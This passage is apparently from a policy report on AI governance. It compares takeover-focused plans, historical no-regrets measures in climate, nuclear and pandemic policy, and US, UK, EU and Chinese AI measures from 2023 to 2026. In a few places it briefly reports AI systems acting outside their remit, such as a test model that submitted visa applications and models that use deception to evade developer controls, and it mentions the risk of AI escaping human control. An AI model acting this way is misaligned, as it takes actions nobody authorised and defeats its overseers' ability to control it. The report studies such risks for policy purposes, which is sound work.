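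One of Plan A's authors expects sufficiently competent AI systems to solve nearly all such problems and thinks people should mostly leave the work to them. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people cannot always delegate these problems to future AI. Some decisions may come before any trustworthy system exists and be hard to reverse. Planners who focus on takeover can reply that nothing else will matter if humanity loses control. But Kokotajlo's estimate of a 15% chance of total catastrophe under Plan A leaves an 85% chance that the other decisions will matter a great deal.

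### Countries other than the United States and China

MIRI's agreement would begin with an Executive Council of two members, the United States and China. Scher and colleagues chose a small council because the agreement can adapt faster when fewer governments must approve a change. Other powerful states could join the council later. The remaining states would receive security and access to AI for permitted uses, and might face sanctions if they refused to take part.

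Plan A would eventually include every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. Other countries would host data centres that a rival could destroy without starting a war. China would build in Canada and the United States in Mongolia. A critic quoted by Mowshowitz cannot imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if China chose Canada because it would be an easy target for the United States. Mowshowitz thinks voters might accept them if the economic terms were good enough.

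Alexander's summary in Astral Codex Ten places the chip industry in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". Taiwan, where TSMC is based, might not accept being called a client state. Krier complains that Plan A does not say what happens to Taiwan and assumes the rest of the world will watch peacefully. The planners' reply explains why China might want a deal but does not mention Taiwan.

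Other writers start from what these countries might want. *How to make the future better* suggests protecting national sovereignty after human-level AI arrives, so that other countries feel less need to race. It also suggests a multilateral AI project, or a larger role in the chip supply chain for democracies other than the United States. It warns that some of these steps could contribute to an arms race.

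*Pragmatic pluralism* (2025), a study from Cambridge's Bennett School, examined 327 policy documents from the African Union, the G20 and the regional groups APEC and ASEAN. It found that these forums prefer to cooperate on concrete problems such as education and climate adaptation, and to accept different rules that achieve the same result. For example, ASEAN's voluntary standards and the European Union's laws might both reduce algorithmic bias. Where governments have few trained staff, the forums rely more on sharing skills than on punishment.

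Treaty planners could use the last finding, because many countries would need help to train chip inspectors. Flexible rules suit a halt less well, because Scher and colleagues think nobody can be allowed to build superintelligence even once, so a voluntary standard would not be equivalent to a ban. The study is also an imperfect outside view, since the United States and China belong to both APEC and the G20. A government's views on algorithmic bias are weak evidence of what it would accept in a treaty on superintelligence.

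The planners have thought about how to get other countries to comply, but less about what those countries would ask for in return. This is the most likely blind spot in the plans. The evidence is not conclusive, because the AI Futures Project admits that it knows much more about AI than about the politics of AI, and would like someone to write a detailed scenario for an international AI project. It could test its current plan by asking officials from Taiwan, Canada and Mongolia to draft the terms on which their countries would take part.

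## What no-regrets policies achieved in climate, nuclear and pandemic policy

Rival camps have supported the same policies before. Republicans and Democrats who disagreed about climate change both backed energy efficiency, and Cold War hawks and arms controllers both wanted to detect Soviet nuclear tests. Governments carried out some of these shared policies and neglected others, and researchers have since measured a few of the results.

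### Energy efficiency as climate policy

In 1991 C. Boyden Gray, then White House counsel, and the lawyer David Rivkin proposed a "no regrets" environmental policy. According to a summary in the Congressional Research Service's *Global Climate Change*, federal agencies would consider how their options affected the climate and, when two ways of reaching a goal looked about equally good, choose the one that protected the climate more.

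The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, used a broader definition in 1995. Its *Summary for Policymakers* defines a no-regrets measure as one whose benefits apart from limiting climate change, such as lower energy bills and cleaner air, at least equal its cost to society.

Energy efficiency was the main example of a no-regrets climate policy. The IPCC reported agreement that gains of perhaps 10–30% above existing trends, over two to three decades, would cost nothing or save money. People usually make profitable investments without a government's help, and the IPCC accepted that these savings depended on there being market failures or institutional barriers that governments could remove cheaply. It also thought the risk of climate damage gave governments reason to go beyond no-regrets measures.

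American leaders of both parties adopted the idea. Parker and Blodgett (2008), in *U.S. Global Climate Change Policy*, cite a 1991 National Academy of Sciences estimate that the country could cut emissions by 10–40% of their 1990 level at low cost or a net saving. In 1992 the United States joined a UN convention that set a non-binding target for rich countries to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. George H. W. Bush and then Bill Clinton pursued the target mostly through voluntary programmes for efficient lighting, motors and buildings.

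The programmes missed the target by a wide margin. Bush's plan forecast that emissions would rise by 1.4–6% by 2000, compared with 13% if the government did nothing. Emissions actually rose by about 14%. The Clinton administration mainly blamed unexpected economic growth and Congress's failure to fund the programmes fully.

Figures from Clinton's plans, reported by the Congressional Research Service, largely support the first explanation. In 1993 officials expected the plan to save 109 million tonnes of carbon equivalent. By 1997 they had lowered this estimate to 76 million, and their forecast of emissions without the plan had risen by 157 million. Underestimated growth therefore accounted for about five-sixths of the gap, and programmes that saved less than expected accounted for the rest. Even if every programme had worked as planned, emissions would have been well above the target.

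### The Michigan experiment

The American programmes relied on engineers' predictions of how much energy a measure would save. *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?* (Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram, 2018) tested such predictions on the Weatherization Assistance Program, which pays for insulation, new furnaces and draught-proofing in poor families' homes. Auditors enter details of each home into a computer model that predicts the savings. The programme pays only for measures whose predicted savings at least cover their cost, so every measure it funded was no-regrets according to the model.

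The researchers could not refuse help to families who were entitled to it, so they randomised encouragement instead. They randomly picked about a quarter of 34,161 Michigan households that probably qualified. Their staff made almost 7,000 initial visits to these homes, made phone calls and helped with the paperwork. About 6% of the encouraged households had the work done, compared with fewer than 1% of the others.

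Because the encouragement was assigned at random, any difference in energy use between the groups should come from the extra homes that joined. If participation is five percentage points higher in the encouraged group and average energy use is 1% lower, the extra homes must have saved about 20% on average. The experiment found savings of roughly that size, much less than the model had predicted.

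| Average for homes that joined because of the encouragement | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Energy saved per year (million British thermal units) | 56 | 17 |
| Money saved per year | $653 | $232 |
| Value of savings over the life of the work | $9,810 | $2,349 |
| Annual return if the household had paid | about 12% | −2.3% |
| Cost per ton of carbon dioxide avoided | $38 | $201 |

The work cost $4,585 per home, about twice the central estimate of what it saved. Assuming longer lifespans for the improvements and lower discount rates raises that estimate to about $3,500 at most. The annual return to society was −7.8%, counting the benefit of lower emissions and valuing energy at what it costs to supply.

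Surveyors measured indoor temperatures and found no significant difference, which is evidence against one possible explanation, that families had used the savings to keep their homes warmer. Fowlie and colleagues suspect that the model was at fault, since it overestimated the homes' gas use before the work by more than 25%.

The study covers poor households in one state and does not show that other efficiency policies, such as appliance standards, also lose money. The US Department of Energy credited the programme with large health benefits, including nearly $5,000 per home from fewer deaths. That figure is based on a survey question about whether anyone had needed medical attention because the home was too hot or cold, so Fowlie and colleagues reject it. The IPCC noted in 1995 that many evaluations of efficiency programmes found good returns. But according to Fowlie and colleagues, organisations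 with a stake in the result often commission such evaluations, and many lack a proper control group.

Whether a measure is no-regrets depends on its actual costs and benefits, but governments have to choose measures based on forecasts. The Michigan programme applied a strict cost-benefit test to every home and still lost money because the forecasts were wrong.

### Did easy measures delay hard ones?

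Critics of no-regrets policies say governments used them to delay costlier action. The Congressional Research Service lends this some support. The belief that modest cuts would cost almost nothing allowed both administrations to avoid asking Congress for new regulatory powers. Bush's plan mostly listed existing and planned activities and expressly did not seek to recommend more.

The phrase was also vague enough to suit people with very different aims. Adler, Crews and colleagues used it in *Greenhouse Policy Without Regrets* (2000) for a free-market approach to climate change. Lamb and colleagues (2020) later listed pushing "non-transformative solutions" among arguments that delay climate action.

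Stern (2020), in *Well-meaning discourses of climate delay*, replies that campaigners can also cause delay by insisting on transformational change and rejecting smaller steps. Someone who questions a costly policy may not be trying to delay anything. Lamb and Mattila (2025), in *Intent in climate delay discourses*, note that such doubts can be citizens' legitimate concerns.

In the United States, no-regrets programmes probably made inaction on climate easier to defend, but the main obstacle to stronger measures was opposition to their cost. Several senators worried about the cost of the 1992 climate convention and accepted it only because its targets were not binding. By 1997 governments had begun negotiating binding limits, partly because the voluntary approach had failed. That year the Senate voted 95–0 against joining any agreement that would seriously harm the economy or that set limits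 for rich countries alone. The American case therefore does not show that stronger measures would have passed if the easy ones had not existed.

### Four nuclear measures

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, the hotline, which opened that August. It was cheap and required neither side to give up weapons. Republicans still complained in their 1964 platform that the government had opened such a line to an enemy before a friend.

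American and Soviet leaders used the hotline during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, when both countries had warships in the Mediterranean. President Johnson used it to explain why American aircraft had taken off after Israel attacked a US ship. Nobody can show that the hotline prevented a war, but it worked when leaders needed it. Operators at both ends sent test messages every hour, so they would have noticed a fault quickly.

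Permissive action links are locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. Fred Iklé, who later became a senior Pentagon official under President Reagan, recommended locks in a 1958 RAND study. President Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in Europe in 1962. The locks helped prevent unauthorised use, as arms controllers wanted, and let hawks keep weapons close to the front, on allied territory, without losing control of them.

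Some commanders feared that the locks would stop weapons from working in a war, and the military took years to fit them more widely. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that for years the Air Force set the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros, which the Air Force denies. If Blair was right, officials could have reported that the locks were in place even though they offered almost no protection.

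The United States also shared information about the locks with the Soviet Union. Rendall and colleagues see this as a precedent for AI, since no country gains when a rival loses control of a superintelligence, which gives each a reason to share solutions to alignment. The comparison works best for methods that do not also make AI more capable, because a lock does not make a weapon more powerful, whereas some alignment research has made AI systems much more useful.

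The third measure followed the failed coup in Moscow in August 1991. Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican, persuaded the Senate to vote 86–8 to let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million to help secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. Congress had just abandoned a larger package that included humanitarian aid, so the narrower purpose seems to have helped the measure pass. Hawks could support the programme because it removed weapons aimed at the United States, and arms controllers could support it because it kept weapons away from smugglers.

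The Nunn-Lugar programme has the clearest physical results of the four. Over two decades it helped deactivate more than 7,600 strategic warheads, and Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus gave up the weapons they had inherited. In 1994 American teams removed about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a poorly protected site in Kazakhstan. Some of this might have happened without American money, since the three countries also wanted security assurances and good relations with the West. Congress withheld money for some projects, and Russia ended most of the cooperation between 2012 and 2014 as relations worsened.

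### Project Vela and the test ban

The fourth measure is the closest precedent for research on verifying AI agreements. The Pentagon's research agency began Project Vela in 1959 to develop ways of detecting nuclear tests underground, in the atmosphere and in space. Supporters of a test ban needed such methods to check compliance. Hawks also wanted to know what the Soviet Union was testing, with or without a treaty.

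In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Fist and colleagues cite Vela as a model for a new AI verification programme, and suggest that nuclear history shows verification often has to come before agreement. The history only partly supports this. American aircraft had been collecting radioactive traces of Soviet atmospheric tests since 1949, so the two sides could largely monitor such a ban without Vela. The first Vela satellites were launched in October 1963, a few days after the treaty came into force. The biggest change since 1959 was political, as the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev.

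Difficulties with verification limited what the test ban treaty could cover. Scientists could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, but the Soviet Union offered two or three. The negotiators left out underground tests, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. American military chiefs supported the treaty on conditions that included a strong underground testing programme and better monitoring.

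Later events show that good detection is not enough either. By the 1990s seismologists could identify much smaller explosions, thanks partly to instruments Vela had paid for. Governments finished negotiating a treaty to ban all tests in 1996, but the US Senate rejected it three years later, and it has never come into force. Detections can also be disputed. In 1979 a Vela satellite recorded a double flash over the South Atlantic that looked like a nuclear explosion, and American experts never agreed whether it was one.

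Research on detection made a test ban easier to accept and allowed it to cover more tests, but leaders acted only when they wanted an agreement. For AI, this is a reason to start detection research early, since political interest may appear suddenly after a crisis and soon fade. Negotiators in 1963 could leave out the tests they could not verify, but an AI treaty that left out hidden data centres might omit the most dangerous activity.

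### Pandemic plans and COVID-19

Preparing for pandemics had broad support well before 2020. In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States ranked first, Britain second and New Zealand 35th. The average score was about 40 out of 100, and the researchers warned that no country was fully prepared.

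COVID-19 reached most of those countries within months. More than 1.1 million Americans died of it, and the United States and Britain both did badly compared with many other rich countries. New Zealand closed its borders and had fewer deaths than usual in the first two years. In 2022, researchers compared 177 countries in *The Lancet* and found that scores on preparedness indexes did not predict infection or death rates, and that people's trust in their government and in one another was a better predictor.

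The index may have been more informative than those results suggest, because countries with good laboratories find more of their cases and countries with older populations lose more people to the disease. Writing in *BMJ Global Health* in 2023, Ledesma and colleagues adjusted for unreported deaths and for age, and found that countries with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality. Some of the team had worked on the index. Even so, a high score did not guarantee a good response, because much of the index measured plans, laws and facilities rather than how leaders would use them.

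Some governments had tested their plans but did not fully act on the results. In 2016 Britain held Exercise Cygnus, which simulated a severe influenza pandemic. The organisers concluded that the country could not cope with one, but officials had completed only some of the recommended improvements when COVID-19 arrived.

Britain had also bought a large stockpile of the influenza drug Tamiflu. A Labour government began the purchases and the Conservative-led coalition continued them. By 2013 Britain had spent £424 million on the drug, and the health department had written off £74 million worth, mainly because hospitals and other bodies had not recorded whether they had stored it properly.

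The evidence for Tamiflu then came into question. Researchers from Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, had spent years asking the manufacturer, Roche, for the full reports of its trials. Their 2014 review found that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms from 7 days to 6.3, but found no good evidence that it reduced hospital admissions or serious complications. Another group studied about 29,000 patients hospitalised in the 2009 influenza pandemic and found fewer deaths among those who took drugs of this type. That study received money from Roche and was not a randomised trial, but the trials Cochrane reviewed included few seriously ill people.

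A government facing a deadly influenza pandemic might reasonably have bought Tamiflu on such evidence. The larger mistake was preparing mainly for influenza. Tamiflu does not work against coronaviruses, so the stockpile did not help against COVID-19 in 2020.

Masks would have helped with either disease. The US national stockpile gave out about 85 million N95 masks in the 2009 pandemic, and the government largely failed to replace them. In early 2020 the stockpile had around 12 million, while officials thought a severe pandemic could require up to 3.5 billion in a year. Other spending had seemed more urgent once the 2009 pandemic was over, even though nobody had decided that masks were useless.

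### How far the precedents apply to AI

These few well-known cases cannot show how often shared measures succeed, but they suggest that measures in regular use are more likely to last. The hotline survived partly because both governments kept using it, while the mask stockpile sat in warehouses where few people noticed it shrinking. An AI company that guards its model weights against ordinary criminals has a daily reason to maintain that protection, but a government team that exists only for an AI emergency is easier to cut. Rendall and colleagues warn that early success in aligning AI could make people complacent, just as decades without nuclear war have led states to behave as if deterrence will always work.

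The Michigan study and Exercise Cygnus also give reasons not to judge AI measures by their designs. The public learns as little from the number of companies with safety policies, or of countries with testing institutes, as from a score for pandemic preparedness. It would be more useful to know whether an outside team can still steal a company's model weights and how quickly staff can shut down a model. Governments should pay for independent checks and publish the failures, because agencies and suppliers both gain from optimistic estimates. Legislators could also reduce the risk of delay by setting a deadline for deciding on costlier measures, such as limits on training.

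AI differs from these fields most in how fast it moves. The Michigan researchers began their experiment in 2011 and published the final results in 2018. Four years passed between the start of Project Vela and the test ban, and the Nunn-Lugar programme ran for two decades. In August 2026 Fist and colleagues estimated that the United States had about four months to strengthen its defences before Chinese organisations could widely use models as capable as Claude Mythos. An AI policy could be obsolete before a study as careful as the Michigan one was finished.

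Some evaluations can also be done faster. Researchers can rerun a test on an AI model hundreds of times in a day, whereas the Michigan team had to wait through several winters. But recruiting inspectors, building secure data centres and negotiating with China still take years. Rendall and colleagues add that AI capabilities are harder to count than planes or missiles, and that an intelligence explosion could shift the balance of power very quickly.

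Delay is more dangerous in AI policy than it was in climate policy. When voluntary climate programmes failed in the 1990s, governments could still adopt stronger ones, though later emissions cuts had to be steeper. If AI systems escape human control, governments may have no later chance to impose the measures they postponed.

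## Which shared measures governments adopted, 2023 to 2026

It is too early to measure how well most AI policies work, but official documents show which shared measures governments have adopted and in what form. The form matters because it determines whether a measure is binding. In December 2026, independent audits of AI developers were a legal duty starting in 2028 in Illinois, a voluntary promise at the White House and a proposal in Congress.

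### Scores for four governments

In the scores below, a measure counts as adopted if a binding rule or a working institution covers most of it. It counts as partly adopted if a rule covers only some of it, or if the government relies on voluntary promises or policy statements. It counts as reversed if a later administration ended it without a replacement. Bills don't count until they pass. Secret programmes don't count either, so the scores may understate what China and the intelligence agencies are doing.

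| Shared measure | United States | United Kingdom | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure model weights | Partly (state laws and federal memorandum, 2026) | Partly (voluntary, 2024) | Adopted (law, 2025) | Not adopted |
| Track AI chips | Reversed (order of 2023, revoked 2025) | Not adopted | Not adopted | Not adopted |
| Government testing capacity | Partly (voluntary scheme, 2026) | Adopted (institute, 2023) | Adopted (law, 2025–26) | Partly (regulation, 2023) |
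| Incident reporting and emergency powers | Partly (state laws, 2026) | Not adopted | Adopted (law, 2025–26) | Partly (national plan, 2025) |
| Alignment research | Partly (Action Plan, 2025) | Adopted (grants, 2025) | Partly (general research funds) | Partly (state research grants) |

The EU has gone furthest in law and the UK in building expertise. The UK's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a grant programme that began in July 2025 with £15 million. None of the four governments has a public registry of AI chips, although nearly all the plans support tracking them.

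### Two American reversals

The United States came closest to a registry with President Biden's order of 30 October 2023, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies. Developers had to report any training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, how they protected the resulting weights and how the model performed in safety tests. Owners of large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

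The order combined three of the shared measures, but its threshold for clusters was 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s, far above MIRI's proposed threshold of 16 H100s.

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He did so through "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions", an order that cancelled many of Biden's policies at once, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal the AI order. The revocation therefore does not show that officials had weighed the reporting rule and found it harmful. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent version of the rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when Trump took office.

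The other measure reversed was the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last week. The rule let close allies buy advanced chips fairly freely, capped sales to most other countries and kept existing bans on sales to China and other adversaries. It also restricted exports of the weights of the most capable closed models. It was mainly an export control, but enforcing the caps would have required officials to count chips country by country.

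Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), describes what followed as a policy of non-enforcement, so the rule may still be law, though companies can ignore it.

### What became law

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has the most complete set of binding rules. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. Since August 2025, providers of such models have had to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It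 can also conduct its own evaluations of models and require providers to restrict, withdraw or recall them. These powers are four months old, so it is too early to judge how firmly the Commission will use them.

In the United States, states have passed the binding rules. California's legislature first approved SB 1047, which would have restricted models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and created a state agency to oversee their development. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, quoted in the California Assembly's analysis of a later bill, he agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he wanted a solution based on better evidence about how AI systems were developing.

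A year later he signed SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure and took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights, and they must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects, in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), that the law provides for no emergency response, so officials might learn of an imminent catastrophe and have no special authority to stop it.

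New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day and will require annual independent audits from 2028. Global Relay's *Illinois imposes transparency and safety standards on frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315 as bipartisan and the strongest such framework in the country at the time.

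China's rules are binding but have a different purpose. Under a regulation that took effect in August 2023, companies must pass a security assessment before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The assessment mostly checks for politically sensitive and other banned content. The regulation exempts models that companies do not offer to the public, so it would not cover an intelligence explosion inside a laboratory. A 2025 revision of China's national emergency plan also covers AI risks.

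The UK has no equivalent statute. Its main agreement with companies dates from May 2024, when 16 developers promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks and protect unreleased weights.

### What Washington did by order and agreement

In September 2023 eight AI companies joined seven others in promising the Biden administration that they would test and secure their models. These voluntary agreements were meant to be temporary, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called them "an important bridge to government action". Three years later, federal testing policy still depends on what developers agree to do.

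Trump's main contribution is Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, which created the voluntary testing scheme described earlier. An earlier draft provided for 90 days of pre-release access to models, rather than 30, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Trump withdrew that draft in May amid concerns that it could hurt US competitiveness, as Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* notes.

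*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, adds that nothing in the testing section authorises a mandatory licence. Much of the rest is about defending computer networks. The order tells agencies to protect their own systems and set up a clearinghouse where government and industry can coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. It also aims to get defensive tools to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Nearly every plan supports resilience measures of this kind. But as the Congressional Research Service points out, the order relies on existing budgets, and it is unclear who will pay for the clearinghouse.

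Three days later Trump signed a memorandum directing defence, energy and intelligence officials to help companies secure their data centres and advanced AI. The memorandum is the closest thing to a federal policy on weight security, but it doesn't set a standard.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department made an exception to the voluntary approach by requiring export licences for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The government did not publish the directive, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Mayer Brown reports that the department relied on a 2018 law about emerging technologies and on a rule meant to keep goods from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

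Both parts of the legal argument were new. The department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and it had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests some legislators thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5.

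On the same day, another developer said it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request. The company may have agreed willingly, but it had just seen a competitor lose access to all its customers, so it is hard to call the scheme purely voluntary. The episode also fits Winter and Bullock's prediction that a government without prepared powers will improvise cruder ones.

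### Deadlines without penalties

Trump has called his September 2026 accord with six AI companies "morally binding". His AI task force, the Super Intelligence (SI) Force, then told companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their systems. Semafor's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026) described this as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies.

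The task force adopted its charter on 15 October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026), this gave it until 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. It plans a system through which companies would warn the government early of breaches and jailbreaks. It also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, but discussed no new laws or rules.

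In early December the task force and the six companies added dates to the accord. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

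The pledges remain voluntary, and the companies have not agreed when the auditors must finish. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract before anyone has examined a model. The dates still make the accord easier to check than it was in September, because outsiders can ask in January whether each company has an auditor and what the auditor is allowed to see.

### Bills before Congress in December 2026

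Congress has been slower. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The bill to write CAISI into law has also cleared a House committee.

Three bills would go much further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a testing regime and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

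| Bill | Main sponsors | Who would test models | Distinctive power |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside companies | Binding safety standards and limits on the pace of development |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (Democrat) | Independent organisations | Government approval before any release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan (Democrat) | Independent organisations | Power to block models, but no binding federal safety standards |

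The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the plans to slow development. Its sponsors announced an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The bill would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gained capabilities and require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

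The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those provisions would start in July 2028, which may be too late if OpenAI's forecast for automated AI researchers is right, though CAISI would need the time to hire staff.

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, although earlier federal proposals would have. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, sought uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft would have let the federal government block unsafe models and would have overridden state laws.

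A single national law could weaken protections as well as extend them. In *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Future of Privacy Forum compared the draft Great American AI Act with the California and New York laws. Unlike the state laws, the draft would count some events that caused no actual harm as critical safety incidents. But it would not count cases in which a model used deception to evade its developer's controls, which the state laws do.

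Every bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Contested measures

The same scoring can be applied to measures on which the plans disagree.

| Contested measure | United States | United Kingdom | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on AI chips or chipmaking technology | Adopted (rules since 2022, partly relaxed) | Partly (some chip technology, 2024) | Partly (Dutch controls on equipment) | Not adopted |
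| Power to block a model | Partly (export licence, June 2026) | Not adopted | Adopted (law, 2026) | Adopted for public services (regulation, 2023) |
| Official support for openly released models | Partly (Action Plan, 2025) | Not adopted | Partly (lighter duties in law) | Partly (state policy) |
| Ban on superintelligence | Not adopted | Not adopted | Not adopted | Not adopted |

The ban has supporters in Congress. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and other lawmakers unveiled a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

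If agreement among planners led governments to act, governments should have adopted shared measures more often than contested ones. The difference was slight, with 14 of the 20 scores for shared measures (70%) showing at least partial adoption, compared with nine of 16 for contested measures (56%). But the contested measures include the ban, which was always unlikely to pass. Without it, their share rises to nine of 12 (75%), so the result depends on which measures are compared.

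Differences among the shared measures fit the theory better. Testing capacity and alignment research had support in every column of the earlier comparison, and all four governments have adopted them at least in part. However, a government can also begin both with a modest grant and without forcing anyone to do anything.

Timing is a bigger difficulty, because most of the plans appeared in 2025 or 2026, after Biden's order and the UK's institute (both 2023) and the AI Act (2024). Those later plans cannot have influenced these measures. Planners may instead have recommended measures they had already seen governments try, or planners and governments may both have drawn on an older consensus among specialists, like the one Schuett and colleagues found in their 2023 survey.

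### Rival explanations

Incidents only partly explain why governments adopted these measures. Executive Order 14409 and the Illinois law both came before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach on 21 July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is time-stamped the next morning, so its sponsors must have written most of it before the disclosure.

The breach and other incidents probably affected events that autumn. On 16 September, ARI (2026) and a coalition ranging from Public Citizen to the Institute for Family Studies cited the summer's incidents in a letter urging Senate leaders to pass binding standards. The SI Force's demand for reports followed an incident in which an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. But the incidents had led to warnings and promises, not federal law. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks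 stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of September.

Company interests help explain why so much federal policy is voluntary. The cut from 90 days to 30 suited developers, and the September accord left them largely in charge of their own compliance. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But companies do not always get their way. Anthropic had to switch off its best models in June, and a House committee unanimously approved location checks on chips despite chipmakers' opposition.

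National security explains which subjects the federal government takes up. Its tests measure hacking ability, its memorandum concerns protecting data centres, and its export controls are meant to keep chips and models from rivals. The Congressional Research Service sees a shift from AI safety, such as aligning systems with human values, to AI security, such as defending them against cyberattacks. This would explain the weak federal effort on alignment, but not the EU's rules, which grew out of product safety law, or the state laws, since state legislators had no responsibility for defence.

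California's governor vetoed a demanding bill and signed one that mainly required disclosure, which gives some support to the idea that low cost helps a measure get adopted. But inexpensive measures have also failed. Biden's reporting rule applied to a handful of companies and cost them little, yet it ended within 15 months. The federal government could easily afford the larger budget that Fist and colleagues want for CAISI, but has not provided it.

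The party in power best explains the fate of Biden's order, which Trump campaigned against and revoked on his first day in office. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts Biden's focus on governing risks with Trump's focus on winning a race against China. All three state laws also come from states that Democrats govern. But party has had less influence on the content of policy. The Congressional Research Service notes that some tasks in Executive Order 14409 resemble those in the order Trump revoked, so part of Biden's policy has returned in voluntary form.

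A combination of these explanations fits nearly everything. National security concerns determined which subjects the measures covered, company interests and low cost favoured voluntary forms, a change of party undid the reporting rule, and incidents sped up adoption in late 2026. This fit is weak evidence, because five explanations could account for almost any record with so few cases.

The 36 scores in the tables also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because some of the policies are related, as some of the plans are. One statute produced most of the EU's high scores. New York and Illinois could copy from California, and a single administration made all the federal decisions after January 2025. The totals also depend on the scoring rules. If voluntary promises and policy statements did not count, the United States would keep partial credit for little except its state laws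 and the small testing staff at CAISI.

A few cases can still disprove a sweeping claim. Governments have not set up chip registries even though nearly all the planners support them, so that level of support is not enough to get a measure adopted. California passed SB 53 before any serious AI emergency had occurred there, so legislators do not always need a disaster before they act. Government testing returned under Trump, so a measure can survive the defeat of the party that introduced it, at least in a weaker form.

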